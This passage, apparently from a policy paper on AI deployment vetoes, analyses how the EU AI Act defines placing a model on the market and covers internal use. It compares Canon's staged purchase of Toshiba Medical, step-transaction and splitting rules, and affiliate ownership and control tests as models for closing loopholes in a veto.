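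A drafter can avoid much of this trouble by putting every condition in the sentence that imposes the duty and stating that explanatory text cannot narrow that duty. If management finds an ambiguity shortly before a launch, the committee should decide which reading applies, and the stricter one should apply until the committee decides.

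## What counts as placing a model on the market in the European Union

In the European Union, a developer takes on duties for a model when it places the model on the market. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes this term from product law and defines it by what the developer does. The definition is easy to apply to private previews, free trials and partners' apps, but lawyers still disagree about whether it covers a model that only the developer's own staff use.

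### Three market terms

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the definitions and explain how the Commission, which enforces them, interprets them. "Placing on the market" means "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. "Making available on the market" covers any supply of a model, as part of a commercial activity, for use or distribution in the Union, even if the supply is "free of charge".

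The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it as a download, through an interface for developers, through a cloud service, as a copy on a customer's own machines, in a chatbot or in a mobile app. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as placed on the market as soon as Europeans could use it, even though it was labelled "experimental".

Supplying a model to another company in the EU also counts. If the developer supplies the model to a partner outside the EU, the model reaches the market when the partner sells a product containing it in the EU. The developer is then the "provider", the company that bears the duties, unless it has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the partner is the provider. If Microsoft ran a test in Germany today like the one it ran in India, OpenAI would probably be the provider of the model inside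 the search engine.

The third term, "putting into service", applies only to AI systems. A system is a model together with whatever people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The article on the Act's scope covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models, roughly those that can do a wide range of tasks, it mentions only placing on the market. "Own use" is therefore omitted for models, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate, as Allen did in the Warner case.

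### The dispute over internal use

In a memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, Pistillo finds four ways in which Article 2(1), on scope, could cover internal use. The most natural is through "own use". A developer that gives a coding agent to its engineers in Dublin has arguably put a system into service, since the definition of a system does not require the user to be an outsider.

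Pistillo also considers whether the developer has placed the system on the market. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context", and a 2023 EU regulation on deforestation extends a similar phrase to use in the trader's own business. He has doubts about treating such use as placing a system on the market, because that would remove most of the difference between placing it on the market and putting it into service.

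The other two arguments depend on where people are. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses a system under their own authority. This could include a developer's European office. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies if people use a system's output in the Union, so a Californian developer might be covered if it sends research produced by an internal system to colleagues in Paris.

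All four arguments concern systems, whereas the duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks apply to models. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The Act would then apply to the model inside the agent because the Dublin office uses the agent. Pistillo thinks this would cover most internal use, because a model needs tools, permissions and computing resources to do much useful work, and adding them turns it into a system.

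The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports the opposite view because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo replies that if internal use did not count, the Act would cover a company's internal use of weak, specialised systems but not of its most capable models. That would be an odd result, although he concedes in a footnote that legislators may have meant the duties for models to be lighter.

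Another objection relies on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could argue that this covers a model helping to design its successor. Pistillo answers that "sole" makes the exemption narrow, and that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour would therefore be exempt, but a model that makes the company's processors run more efficiently would not.

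The analogy helps with easy cases but is less useful for harder ones. AI research has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and Pistillo points out that some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. A discovery made out of curiosity can also end up in a later product.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a company puts a system into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending at the first deployment, whether to staff or to customers. The date of that deployment may be unclear, because staff often do real work with a model that researchers are still changing, as Kwon and Casper noted of the American laws.

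In his reconciliation of the provisions, the Act does not apply while a company is only building a model. It applies once the company puts a system containing the model to use, internally or externally, unless the model or system exists purely for scientific research. The Act does not cover a model that the company has neither built into a working system nor placed on the market on its own.

The difficulty with this is a later sentence in Recital 97, which says the duties for models "should in any case not apply" to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not answer it. He also cites the Commission's example of a model used for "internal processes" but omits its qualification. That qualification closely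 follows the recital, limiting the example to processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

Pistillo's best argument depends on one sentence of Recital 97, so he can hardly disregard another. On a narrower and more convincing reading, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to something the company sells or if it affects people's rights. This could still cover a good deal. Screening job applicants affects their rights, and a model that checks every answer from a public chatbot may be essential to the service. A model that writes code for the next product is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that the model was useful but not essential, since engineers would have written the same code more slowly.

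Whether a model kept in-house can count as placed on the market remains unsettled. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice, which does not seem to have ruled on the question, can interpret the Act authoritatively. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the issue more urgent, because OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) instead argues that the Act has a structural gap, because its duties apply only once a model is on the market and the models in the attack were still in testing.

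A deployment veto can avoid arguments over whether a model has been placed on the market by covering "use by anyone, including the developer's own staff" and then listing the internal uses that need no approval. It would also help to leave out the word "essential", because the developer knows far more than the committee about what it could do without.

### When a later version is the same model

Placing a model on the market means making it available for the *first* time, so a developer can place each model on the market only once. An updated version is therefore placed on the market separately only if it counts as a new model. The Commission interprets "the same model" broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before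 or after launch, is part of the same lifecycle. This includes work that others do on the developer's behalf, so hiring a contractor to fine-tune the model does not produce a new one.

Suppose a developer launches a model in September and trains it further the next spring, making it much better at finding security flaws. The Commission considers this the same model, even if the developer renames it. The developer must keep its documentation up to date and continue to assess risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

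This definition works well for continuing duties but would be a poor one to copy into a veto. If a committee approved the first release of each "model" in this sense, its September vote would also cover the more dangerous version in spring. The committee would need a separate power to review material changes, with a threshold for what is material.

The Commission mentions distillation as one reason why it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Its guidelines do not make clear whether a student model with a large pre-training run of its own starts a new lifecycle or continues its teacher's.

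The broad definition may also prolong an exemption. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. If later versions count as the same model, a developer could apparently keep improving an old model and still claim the 2027 deadline. A board that exempts existing models from a new veto should limit the exemption to the exact versions in use on the day the veto takes effect.

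### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission, however, treats an independent company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

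Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model becomes the provider if it uses 2.1 × 10^25 operations (35 per cent of the original amount), but not if it uses 1.2 × 10^25 (20 per cent). Both amounts would exceed the 15 per cent threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for a different purpose.

The result can change if the company does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations would now be well over the threshold, although it had done the same work. For other general-purpose models, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its customers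 more likely to become providers.

A company that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk must document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The one-third threshold is high, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet it. A spokesperson defended the approach by saying that businesses making small changes should not be "unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. This is a reasonable way to avoid covering too many businesses, given how many modified models exist. However, removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation and may change its risks more than a long period of ordinary training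 would.

The guidelines could still cover that case, because the threshold is only "indicative" and the test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says that a modifier becomes a provider in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when it exceeds the one-third threshold. A company that had removed a model's safeguards using little compute would cite the FAQ, and the Commission would presumably cite the guidelines. A veto clause that uses a number as a guide should also state that the committee can find a change below that number significant.

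### Duties that begin before launch

Some of the Act's duties begin well before anyone places a model on the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which make it a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The notice may therefore be due before the model is usable.

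The developer can argue that its model should not count, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason, because safeguards reduce a risk that the model still poses. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again. A similar burden of proof could have helped OpenAI's critics in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI treated a condition as unmet because it had no proof that the model met the condition.

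The procedure also helps determine which models count as "frontier". The Commission judges high-impact capabilities by comparing each model with the most advanced ones at the time, so an older design might qualify for exemption as the best models improve. But 10^25 operations remains the starting point, and the developer has to ask for the exemption, whereas OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

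The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Its safety and security chapter calls for measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. Pistillo quotes wording that allows signatories to keep developing a model, supply it or use it only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. A developer therefore gains little by renaming a launch as a preview, because the same condition applies to development and use. Signatories must also report how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models.

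The Code makes the moment of release less important, but it has limits as a precedent for a veto. The signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. Pistillo also points out that even if duties apply before a covered model is launched, this does not establish that the Act covers a model nobody intends to launch. A developer could call its strongest system a permanent research model and argue that no duty ever began, so a board should require notice when a developer plans a large training run, whatever it intends to do with the result.

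### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The power to restrict access is a form of deployment veto, although developers do not need the Commission's approval before they launch.

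Legislators amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, through a law known as the AI Omnibus or digital omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the law postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. These delays do not affect the duties for general-purpose models. The amendments also do not seem to have settled the dispute over internal use, which Andrš was still discussing in September.

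At the end of August, the Commission confirmed that its AI Office had sent formal requests for information to providers of advanced models. Huxiu reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the first request concerned systemic risk. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the summer's incidents as the first test of the new powers. The Commission does not seem to have announced whether internal models fall under the Act.

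The AI Office may not have to decide this question for some time if developers co-operate. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the office. They think the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. A Chinese business report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI published first and contacted the office afterwards.

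The meaning of "market" would matter a great deal if a developer refused to co-operate. An order restricting market access would do little about a model that had never been supplied outside the company, and the Commission might have to show that the Act covered the model before ordering any other measure. A committee with a deployment veto should therefore have the express power to suspend a model's use as well as its supply.

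## Counting staged steps as one: Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems

Merger control requires companies to notify a competition authority before they complete a large acquisition, then wait until the authority clears the deal or, in some countries, until a fixed period ends. The power to refuse clearance is close to a deployment veto, and it gives a company in a hurry the same reason to split one event into steps that seem not to need approval. Canon, the Japanese camera and printer maker, did this in 2016 when it bought Toshiba's medical equipment business. The European Commission and an EU court treated Canon's two steps as one, whereas a Delaware judge in the Greenmont case had considered two connected steps separately.

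### Paying first and taking control later

Toshiba had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and by early 2016 it feared having to report debts greater than its assets. It decided to sell its subsidiary Toshiba Medical Systems and needed to record the proceeds by 31 March, the end of its financial year, which was too soon for competition authorities to review the sale.

The European Commission's *Case M.8179* (2019), the decision fining Canon, describes how the bidders dealt with this. Toshiba first suggested that the buyer take just under 20 per cent of the shares and pay for the rest in advance. Toshiba would have kept control until the authorities cleared the sale, and would have refunded most of the advance if they did not. Canon offered a structure that let Toshiba keep the whole price whatever the authorities decided. Toshiba's managers noted that this structure was risky under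 competition law but accepted it.

Toshiba Medical replaced its 135 million ordinary shares with 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to acquire almost 135 million new shares. On 17 March, MS Holding, a company formed nine days earlier, bought the 20 voting shares for about 800 euros. Canon bought the non-voting share for about 40 euros and the options for about 5.28 billion euros. Freshfields' *European Commission fines Canon €28 million for gun jumping* gives the split as 95 per cent for MS Holding and 5 per cent for Canon. That is correct for the 21 issued shares, but it is a poor guide to who had bought the company because it leaves out the options.

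MS Holding belonged to a businessman, a lawyer and an accountant, whom advisers to Canon and Toshiba had helped to choose. They had agreed to sell their shares back for about 300,000 euros once Canon used its options, and nobody expected them to vote in the meantime. Canon could not use the options until the authorities had cleared the purchase. If any authority refused, Canon could not reclaim its money, but it could sell the options to another buyer.

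Canon was open with the Commission, contacting it six days before signing and explaining the structure in April. It formally notified the purchase in August, the Commission cleared it in September, and Canon took control on 19 December, after China had also cleared it. An anonymous complaint prompted the Commission's investigation into the first step. The complainant wrote the day after Canon announced the deal and relied on public information. If a developer previews an AI model privately, there may be no announcement to alert an outsider.

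### Canon's argument that it had no control

In June 2019 the Commission fined Canon 14 million euros for failing to notify the purchase before starting to carry it out, and another 14 million for starting before clearance. Canon argued that it had not started early, because MS Holding held all the votes until December. The Commission accepted that Canon had not controlled Toshiba Medical during those months, but held that this did not matter.

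The European Commission relied on a 2018 judgment about the accountants Ernst & Young, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that companies begin a merger with any transaction that contributes to the change of control, "in whole or in part, in fact or in law". Canon appealed to the EU's lower court, the General Court, and lost. The court's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (2022) explains that a company either has control or does not, so "partial control" cannot be the test for carrying out part of a merger. On Canon's reading, a buyer could have completed everything except the last formality before anyone reviewed the deal.

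The Commission also had to show that the two steps formed a single deal. Under EU case law, that depends on whether the parties would have agreed to each step without the other. No ordinary seller would sell all the votes in a company worth more than five billion euros for 800 euros, and MS Holding had no use for them except holding them until Canon was ready.

Canon objected that on this view anyone who bought an option over a controlling stake would break the law. The Commission answered that an ordinary option costs a fraction of the price of the shares, and its holder decides later whether to buy, whereas Canon had paid the full value of the company and could not get it back. Canon also argued that the first step was unnecessary, since it could have bought Toshiba Medical in other ways. The Commission judged whether the step was necessary within the structure the parties had chosen. A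 deployment veto needs the same approach, because a developer can nearly always say it could have launched without a preview.

The Ernst & Young judgment also limits the rule. KPMG's Danish firm gave notice to leave the international KPMG network before the authorities cleared its merger with Ernst & Young. The notice was linked to the merger, but the court treated it as preparation because it gave Ernst & Young no influence over the Danish firm. A developer that rents extra servers for a launch is also only preparing. If it sends a partner an encrypted copy of the model and promises the key on approval, it is closer to Canon's position, even though the partner cannot yet use the model.

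*Antitrust* (2022), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports a complaint by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini that the judgment extends the duty to file beyond the transfer of control, which is easy to measure. The complaint is fair, because "contributes to" is vaguer than "acquires", and a buyer may need legal advice to tell which applies.

However, EU law lets the Commission exempt urgent deals from the duty to wait. Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022), in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million*, read the judgment as allowing structures like Canon's only with an express exemption, which Canon did not have. When deciding whether to grant one, the Commission should weigh the harm that waiting would do to the companies against the threat to competition (Merger Regulation, European Union, 2004). A committee with a deployment veto could also grant exemptions,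 for instance when a developer needs to release a safer version quickly.

The purchase raised no competition concerns. The Commission took this into account in setting the fines, but not in deciding whether Canon had broken the rules. The fines came to about 0.5 per cent of the price, which would hardly have deterred a buyer who badly wanted the company. A committee that could only impose penalties would have the same problem, so it also needs the power to suspend access.

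### The American rule on devices for avoidance

American officials answered Canon's argument differently. In the Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019), the government alleged that Canon became the real owner of Toshiba Medical in March 2016, because it alone stood to gain or lose from changes in the company's value. The government asked the court to fine Canon and Toshiba at least $6.36 million each for an alleged breach lasting from March to August. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares merger control with the department, announced a settlement of $2.5 million each and compliance programmes (FTC 2019). Neither company admitted a breach, and no court ruled on the theory.

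The government relied on a rule from 1978, 16 CFR 801.90. If parties use a transaction or other device "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, the authorities must disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. The FTC (2010) gives the example of an owner who agrees to sell a chain of twenty hardware stores to one buyer under five contracts, each covering four stores for 12 million dollars, with completion on five successive days. The duty to notify begins at 50 million dollars, adjusted each year. Each contract is below that figure, but together they total 60 million. Under the rule, the five contracts count as one sale because the parties appear to have split it to avoid the law.

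A purpose test of this kind is flexible because it doesn't depend on how long the parties wait between steps or what form the steps take, but purpose is hard to prove. The FTC considers whether the parties had reasons other than avoidance, according to JD Supra, and Toshiba had a strong reason to sell the subsidiary, since it needed to repair its accounts. In its complaint, the government distinguished this reason for the sale from the reason for its unusual structure, which it said Toshiba and Canon chose to avoid the waiting period. A committee can likewise accept that a developer may have good commercial reasons for releasing a model and still require it to explain why it did so in five steps.

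A developer's lawyers will usually find another explanation for a step that avoids review. In one letter to the FTC, an adviser argued that moving an investor's shares into a trust was not avoidance, because the transfer was genuine and helped with estate planning. The adviser acknowledged that the move would also keep the investor's other holdings out of the filing. Similarly, a developer can use a preview to collect useful feedback and also postpone a review.

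Fixed exemptions also cause trouble. For years, FTC staff held that special dividends, which a company can pay out before a sale to lower its price, could never be avoidance devices. The FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* withdrew that advice. If a safety committee publishes a list of changes that never need approval, it should keep the right to remove items from it.

### Windows, splitting bans and running totals

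Other aggregation rules do not depend on proof of purpose. Article 5(2) of the EU's Merger Regulation treats transactions between the same parties within two years as a single merger occurring on the date of the last one. The rule is simple to apply, but it can join unrelated sales. It also doesn't cover transactions between different parties, so an interim buyer such as MS Holding makes it harder to use. In Canon's case the Commission relied on a broader principle in the regulation's preamble, under which closely connected transactions can count as one merger if, for example, each is a condition of the other.

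The two-year rule can also apply to sales that the parties completed before the last one took the total over the threshold. An authority can order a company to sell a business it has bought, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large online platforms, forbids a company to divide its services, whether by contract, by technical means or in any other way, to stay below the law's numerical thresholds. One of these is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission does not seem to have based a published decision on this ban. In 2023, Apple argued that its App Store was five separate services, one for each kind of device. The Commission counted them as one by interpreting what a "service" was, so it did not need to show that Apple had split anything to avoid the law. For a deployment veto, too, a good definition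 of what to count may be more useful than a ban on splitting it.

California's SB 53 uses a running total to decide which models it covers. A model is covered if its total exceeds 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The law therefore covers a model whose original training and fine-tuning exceed the threshold only when added together, a case that Executive Order 14110 had left unclear. Later modifications count no matter when or why the developer makes them.

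This works well for computation, because all of it goes into one model and the developer can add it up from its records. But the total covers modifications that "the developer" makes, so it is doubtful whether fine-tuning by an independent company counts. The total probably also leaves out most distilled models, as New York's amended law does.

### The three step transaction tests

American courts join steps in tax cases under the step transaction doctrine, which Moore (1989), in *The Sham Transaction Doctrine*, lists among several judicial approaches to tax avoidance. Courts have developed three tests and do not always agree on which to use:

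- **Binding commitment:** when the taxpayer took the first step, it was already legally bound to take the later ones.
- **End result:** the steps were prearranged parts of one plan, intended from the start to reach a particular result.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the steps depended on each other so closely that one would have been pointless without the rest.

Canon's purchase would probably have met the second and third tests. It is doubtful that it would have met the first, because Canon had a right to exercise its options but no duty to. A developer could escape a binding commitment test just as easily by signing no contract for the later stages of a release.

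The interdependence test works better for Canon's case than for AI. MS Holding's purchase made no sense on its own, but a trial with 50 outside users can be worth running even if the developer never launches the model. Each later stage may also be worthwhile on its own, so a developer could reach millions of users through steps that the test would treat as independent.

### One release in five steps

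Suppose a veto requires the committee's approval for any release that gives a model to more than two million new outside users. That threshold is too high for a dangerous model, but it keeps the comparison simple. The developer plans from the start to reach five million people and proceeds as follows. The two right-hand columns assume the committee has not yet voted.

| Step | Date | Who gains access | New users | New users in past six months | Total users |
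|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 February 2027 | Invited testers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 March 2027 | Selected developers | 19,950 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 May 2027 | Subscribers in one country | 1,180,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 4 | 1 December 2027 | Subscribers elsewhere | 1,900,000 | 1,900,000 | 3,100,000 |
| 5 | 1 March 2028 | Anyone with a free account | 1,900,000 | 3,800,000 | 5,000,000 |

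If each step counts separately, none exceeds two million and the committee never votes.

A six-month window requires a vote before step 5, when 3.1 million people already have the model. The developer can avoid that vote by postponing step 5 until 2 June, because step 4 then drops out of the window. A two-year window would require a vote before step 4. Few AI developers would wait two years to avoid a vote, but an unreviewed model could still spread widely before the total reached two million.

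A cumulative threshold also requires a vote before step 4, and waiting longer does not change that. By then, 1.2 million people already have access. A limit of 100,000 would require the vote before step 3, when the model has only 20,000 users.

The end-result test requires a vote before step 1, since the developer already intends to reach five million people. If it had planned only a small trial and decided on a wide launch in October, the vote would come before step 4. The test's weakness is that a plan can be hard to prove, because managers can leave it unwritten or call it a hope. The drafter could presume a plan where the developer has set a launch date, bought capacity for millions of users or promised the model to a partner, unless the developer proves otherwise.

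### Steps that do not belong together

Now suppose that on 1 October 2027 the same developer releases a separate transcription tool to 900,000 hospital workers. The tool uses a different model and is not part of the larger plan. If the window covers all of the developer's releases, the 1.18 million users from step 3 would bring the total to 2.08 million, and the tool would go to the committee. It would also go to the committee under a cumulative threshold for the whole company, where the total would be 2.1 million, but not under the end-result test.

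Both numerical rules work better if they count each model separately, together with its derivatives. If the developer had made the transcription tool by fine-tuning the larger model, adding their users together would be reasonable, because the tool might retain abilities that hospital workers do not need. A separate company-wide total would be useful only for notices.

Even for a single model, a cumulative threshold can treat gradual growth as a series of steps. A model that gains 40,000 customers a month would need a vote in its fifty-first month, although the developer had changed nothing. One unnecessary vote in four years is a small burden, but with a limit of 100,000 the vote would come in the third month, and similar votes would follow unless the committee could approve future growth in advance.

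The end-result test can also be over-inclusive if it treats a hope as a plan. Most developers hope that a successful trial will lead to a launch, so a trial with 50 people would need the same review as a release to five million. That would discourage small trials, which are often how developers find out what is wrong with a model.

A sensible combination is to use a cumulative threshold as the main rule and the end-result test for definite plans:

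> Users who gain access after the committee's last approval count together, however long the developer waits between steps. If the developer has a definite plan to exceed the limit, it must obtain approval before the first step.

The user count should cover one model and its derivatives, and releasing a downloadable copy should count as exceeding the limit, since the developer cannot know how many people will use it. The committee also needs a separate trigger for capabilities, because a release can give the model new tools while staying with the same 50 people.

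The committee could avoid holding five votes by approving the whole plan in February 2027, setting a maximum number of users for each stage and requiring test results before the next one. The developer would then need to return only if it wanted to exceed a maximum, change the model materially or go ahead despite a bad result.

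## Reaching affiliates and licensees

A company is a separate legal person, and its charter binds only its own directors. If a committee stops a developer from launching a model, a sister company under the same parent can still launch it once it has a copy, because the sister company's directors never agreed to ask the committee. An independent company with a licence can do the same. The committee can at least control the handover, which is the developer's own act, so a veto should cover any transfer of a model to another company, related or not.

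After the handover, enforcing the committee's decisions depends on who can make the other company comply. A developer can use its votes to make a subsidiary comply. It has no votes in a sister company, so their common parent has to make the promise. The phrase "controlled affiliates" works in OpenAI's memorandum because the nonprofit is at the top of the group. A licensee shares no parent with the developer and will do only what its contract requires.

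### Control and ownership

SB 53 defines affiliates by control. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries. A group therefore can't avoid the definition by putting a holding company between the developer and the company that launches the model. But the definitions don't include one for control, so there is room to argue about whether a large minority stake or a right to appoint directors counts.

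SB 53 also shows that defining "affiliate" does not by itself bind affiliates. Their revenues count towards its size test, so a group cannot make its training company look small by booking sales elsewhere. But the duties fall on the "frontier developer", the person that trained the model or began to train it. An affiliate that only sells the model is not a frontier developer.

The alternative is an ownership threshold, which the US Commerce Department adopted for export controls in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive American goods and technology only under licence. Until then, the restrictions had applied to a listed company's branches but not to a subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from it. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2025), this allowed listed companies to get around the list by setting up new foreign companies,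 which officials had to keep adding through new rules. The September rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate".

In the notice's example, listed company A owns 35 per cent of company C, and listed company B owns 15 per cent. Together they own 50 per cent, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns half of company D, the restrictions also apply to D, although A and B's combined indirect share of D is only 25 per cent. The rule applies the threshold separately at each level and does not multiply percentages down the chain.

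Indirect ownership is easy to miscalculate. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, did so in its comments to the agency that made the rule. It asked about a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by a second, which is half owned by a third listed company. The Council counted only half of the 25 per cent stake and got a total of 42.5 per cent, below the threshold. Under the rule's wording, the whole stake counts, so the total is 55 per cent. A product team will probably make the same mistake, so a veto that uses percentages should include a worked example.

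### Where the two tests disagree

Suppose a statute gives a regulator a deployment veto over two unrelated developers, A and B, and over their affiliates. Between them, A and B have interests in four other companies.

| Company | Owners and powers | Within a 50% ownership rule? | Within a control test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 30%, B 30%, a pension fund 40%; nobody can direct C alone | Yes, at 60% | No |
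| D | C 50%, a founder 50% with the casting vote | Yes, because C is | No |
| E | A 49%, other investors 51%; a contract lets A appoint most directors | No | Yes |
| F | E 100% | No | Yes, through E |

The ownership rule covers D, even though A and B together hold an indirect share of 30 per cent and neither has any say in what D does. It leaves out E, although A could order E to launch a model. The US-China Business Council criticised the Commerce Department's rule on the same grounds, using the examples of a pair of 30 per cent holders and a single 49 per cent holder with operational control. It called the threshold a "blunt instrument" and suggested applying the rule only where one listed owner has at least half of the company or controls it in some other way. That change would exclude C and D and include E and F.

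OpenAI is a real example of the same mismatch. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit appointed the new corporation's directors but held only about 26 per cent of the shares. Under a 50 per cent ownership test, the two would not have been affiliates.

Regulators know that ownership rules can miss companies controlled by other means. OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, has long used a 50 per cent rule, and its published guidance says the rule does not cover companies that a sanctioned person controls without owning half. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) quotes the Commerce Department as saying that its own rule likewise speaks "only to ownership and not control". To address this, the department warned exporters that they should investigate if a listed company has a significant minority stake in a foreign company, shares directors with it or shows other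 signs of control, treating any of these as a red flag. The association objected that nobody had defined "significant minority ownership" and asked for objective criteria such as board seats, proxy votes and special shares.

The Treasury moved in the same direction in April 2026, when it published guidance on sham transactions. Davis Polk warned in *OFAC guidance on “sham transactions” erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) that the guidance weakened the "bright line" between ownership and control. A fixed threshold gives people something to plan around, as Arnold said of specific anti-avoidance rules. Officials then add vaguer tests to deal with people who keep their ownership at 49 percent.

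A third test is the location of a company's headquarters. The Commerce Department used it in a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The term "ultimate parent" is useful for drafting a deployment veto because that company's promise can bind all the sister companies, though the location of its headquarters has no obvious bearing on the veto.

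An ownership threshold suits export controls better than it suits a veto. The exporter has to obey the export rule, and it can refuse to ship to C whether or not anyone controls C. Under a veto, somebody has to stop the affiliate from launching. Neither A nor B can do that to C, so a clause that ordered them to would either be useless or discourage them from investing. Control is therefore the better main test, with ownership as a presumption:

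> An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller as the developer. Control may be through shares, a contract or any other means. Owning half or more of a company counts as control unless the committee agrees in writing that it does not.

The committee might make an exception because a founder has a casting vote, but the developer would have to ask for one. That is better than the committee finding out after a launch that management had made the decision itself.

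### The burden of tracing owners

The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and the companies that had to apply it complained at once. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that it would add thousands of companies to the restricted lists, and perhaps tens of thousands. It said the government had left industry to assess the risk that goods would reach a listed company. Exporters use commercial databases to find out who owns a customer, but their results differ. The association thought existing tools would probably miss companies owned jointly by several listed parties. It added that authorities in some countries might treat inquiries about a customer's military links as espionage.

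CTA, a trade group for consumer technology companies, called the rule "unworkable" as drafted. The US-China Business Council reported that exporters had suspended shipments of ordinary medical equipment because they could not find out who owned Chinese hospitals.

The department had anticipated some of this. It acknowledged that tracing owners would take longer than checking names against a list, but argued that exporters should already be doing it to comply with the Treasury's rule. It also made exporters strictly liable, so one that made an honest mistake could still face a penalty. An exporter that knew a listed company had a stake but couldn't establish how large the stake was had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption.

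The department expected its main change to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with tens of thousands of newly restricted companies, unless most exporters would stop selling to doubtful customers rather than apply. The business council said that many had done so. An over-broad affiliate clause could have the same effect. A committee might receive few requests and conclude that the clause imposed little burden, when in fact teams had abandoned harmless projects.

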